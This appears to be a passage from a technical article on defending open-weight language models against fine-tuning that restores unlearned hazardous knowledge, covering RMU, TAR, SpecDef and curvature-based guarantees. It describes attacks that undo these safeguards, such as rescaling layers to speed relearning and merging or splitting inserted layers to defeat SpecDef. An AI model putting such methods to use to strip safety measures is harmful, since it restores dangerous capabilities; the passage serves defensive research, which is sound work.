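This argument applies most strongly to activation noising, which aims to remove information from representations. Suppose a layer computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the features from earlier layers. Setting W to zero and b to RMU's target vector minimizes RMU's forget term and makes the output identical for every text. But the derivative of the output with respect to W is φ(x), whatever the value of W, so the layer responds to training exactly as it did before.

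Rosati and colleagues tried something similar on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it so that its activations on two categories of news resembled those on other articles, and its accuracy on the two categories fell to 53.4%, close to guessing. In one run, relearning took 280 steps, but only 25 after the queries and keys were rescaled. Both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates available to the attacker, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the difference. A pretrained model that had never been trained on these categories needed about 75 steps, fewer than the scrubbed model needed before rescaling. Scrubbing had evidently made the categories harder to learn than if the model had never been trained on them, although the comparison is rough because the pretrained model was also poor at the other categories.

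Pruning has a similar weakness. Zeroing one weight in the two-weight model removes the information, but the other weight still carries the gradient. If both weights are zeroed, an attacker can revive them the same way as a fully pruned neuron.

Meta-learning and training under tampering have a better objective, because they act on what happens during an attack. They still can't guarantee resistance, because they train against only a few attacks and a guarantee has to cover every attack in its class. Developers could at least add rescaled copies of the model to the simulated attacks, which would take almost no extra compute.

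Results for existing defences suggest this would be worthwhile. In the February study, Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of several defended models and found none of the unusually large stretching factors that would force an attacker to take small steps. They suspect that these defences make the loss flat in the directions that matter to an attacker. When they rescaled 20 layers by a factor of 10, RMU, which had withstood 510 steps, failed in 23, and RepNoise failed in 26. TAR's average fell to 70 steps, but at least one of its runs diverged. Rescaling also sped up the attack on an undefended Llama, from 100 steps to 20, so the attack does not exploit only the defences.

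### Guarantees from controlling curvature

If information doesn't determine recovery time, a developer could try to control the shape of the loss directly. The February study does this by making the loss steep, the opposite of flattening it. As in the earlier example of a loss with one steep and one shallow direction, this forces the attacker to use small steps. For a well-behaved loss with maximum curvature L, the best method that uses only gradients needs at most about

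$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps to come within ε of the minimum at θ<sub>*</sub>. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 makes this number 100 times as large. It is a number of steps that is always enough, though, and some attacks may need fewer. The formula on its own therefore falls short of the certificate defined above.

To avoid computing Hessians, Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature has a lower bound that depends on the singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Their defence, SpecDef, works in three steps:

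1. Pick a few layers, five at random in the main tests.
2. In each one, multiply the 25 largest singular values by a large number α.
3. Insert an extra linear layer next to it that cancels the change.

Suppose a layer doubles its input, and α is 10,000. The changed layer multiplies the input by 20,000, and the inserted one multiplies the result by 0.0001, so the output is still twice the input. But if a training step moves the inserted weight from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which would normally be a negligible update, the output doubles and the whole model is disrupted.

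SpecDef needs no training data and took under 15 seconds on ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. The researchers applied it to a Llama model from which another method had already unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored 60% accuracy in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps at all five learning rates. Scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point, even at much larger values of α. Three more sophisticated optimisers, including Muon, also failed once α was large enough.

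These results don't contradict the strong claim about small budgets, because the protection fails against a capable attacker. The inserted layer sits next to the one it compensates for, so an attacker can multiply the two matrices to recover the original layer. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this. They also prove that a more general attack would defeat hidden versions, so they did not try to hide the change.

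That attack splits each steep layer into k layers that share the stretching equally. If a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1,000,000, three layers can each stretch it by 100. The model grows in proportion to k, but it becomes trainable again. On a 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000 and ten times as many when it was 10 million. The largest version used 9.3 gigabytes of memory and took 7.5 seconds per step, compared with 2.7 seconds before the expansion. Under standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers all methods that slow training by raising curvature without changing the model's output.

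SpecDef makes training on any text diverge, so it also blocks legitimate fine-tuning. Its developers see it mainly as protection against removing a safeguard by accident. A companion paper from July 2026, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, is aimed at controlling curvature for particular kinds of data. Rosati and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

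In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) combine steep and flat regions of the loss. They, too, consider direct estimates of curvature too computationally demanding for large models, and they extend the theory to favour plateaus, where the loss hardly changes. They report that this made unlearned models more resistant to relearning while largely preserving general ability and the capacity to learn other tasks. Plateaus would avoid SpecDef's worst side effect, but the rescaling attack on existing defences worked by sharpening flat regions, so a convincing test would have to include that attack.
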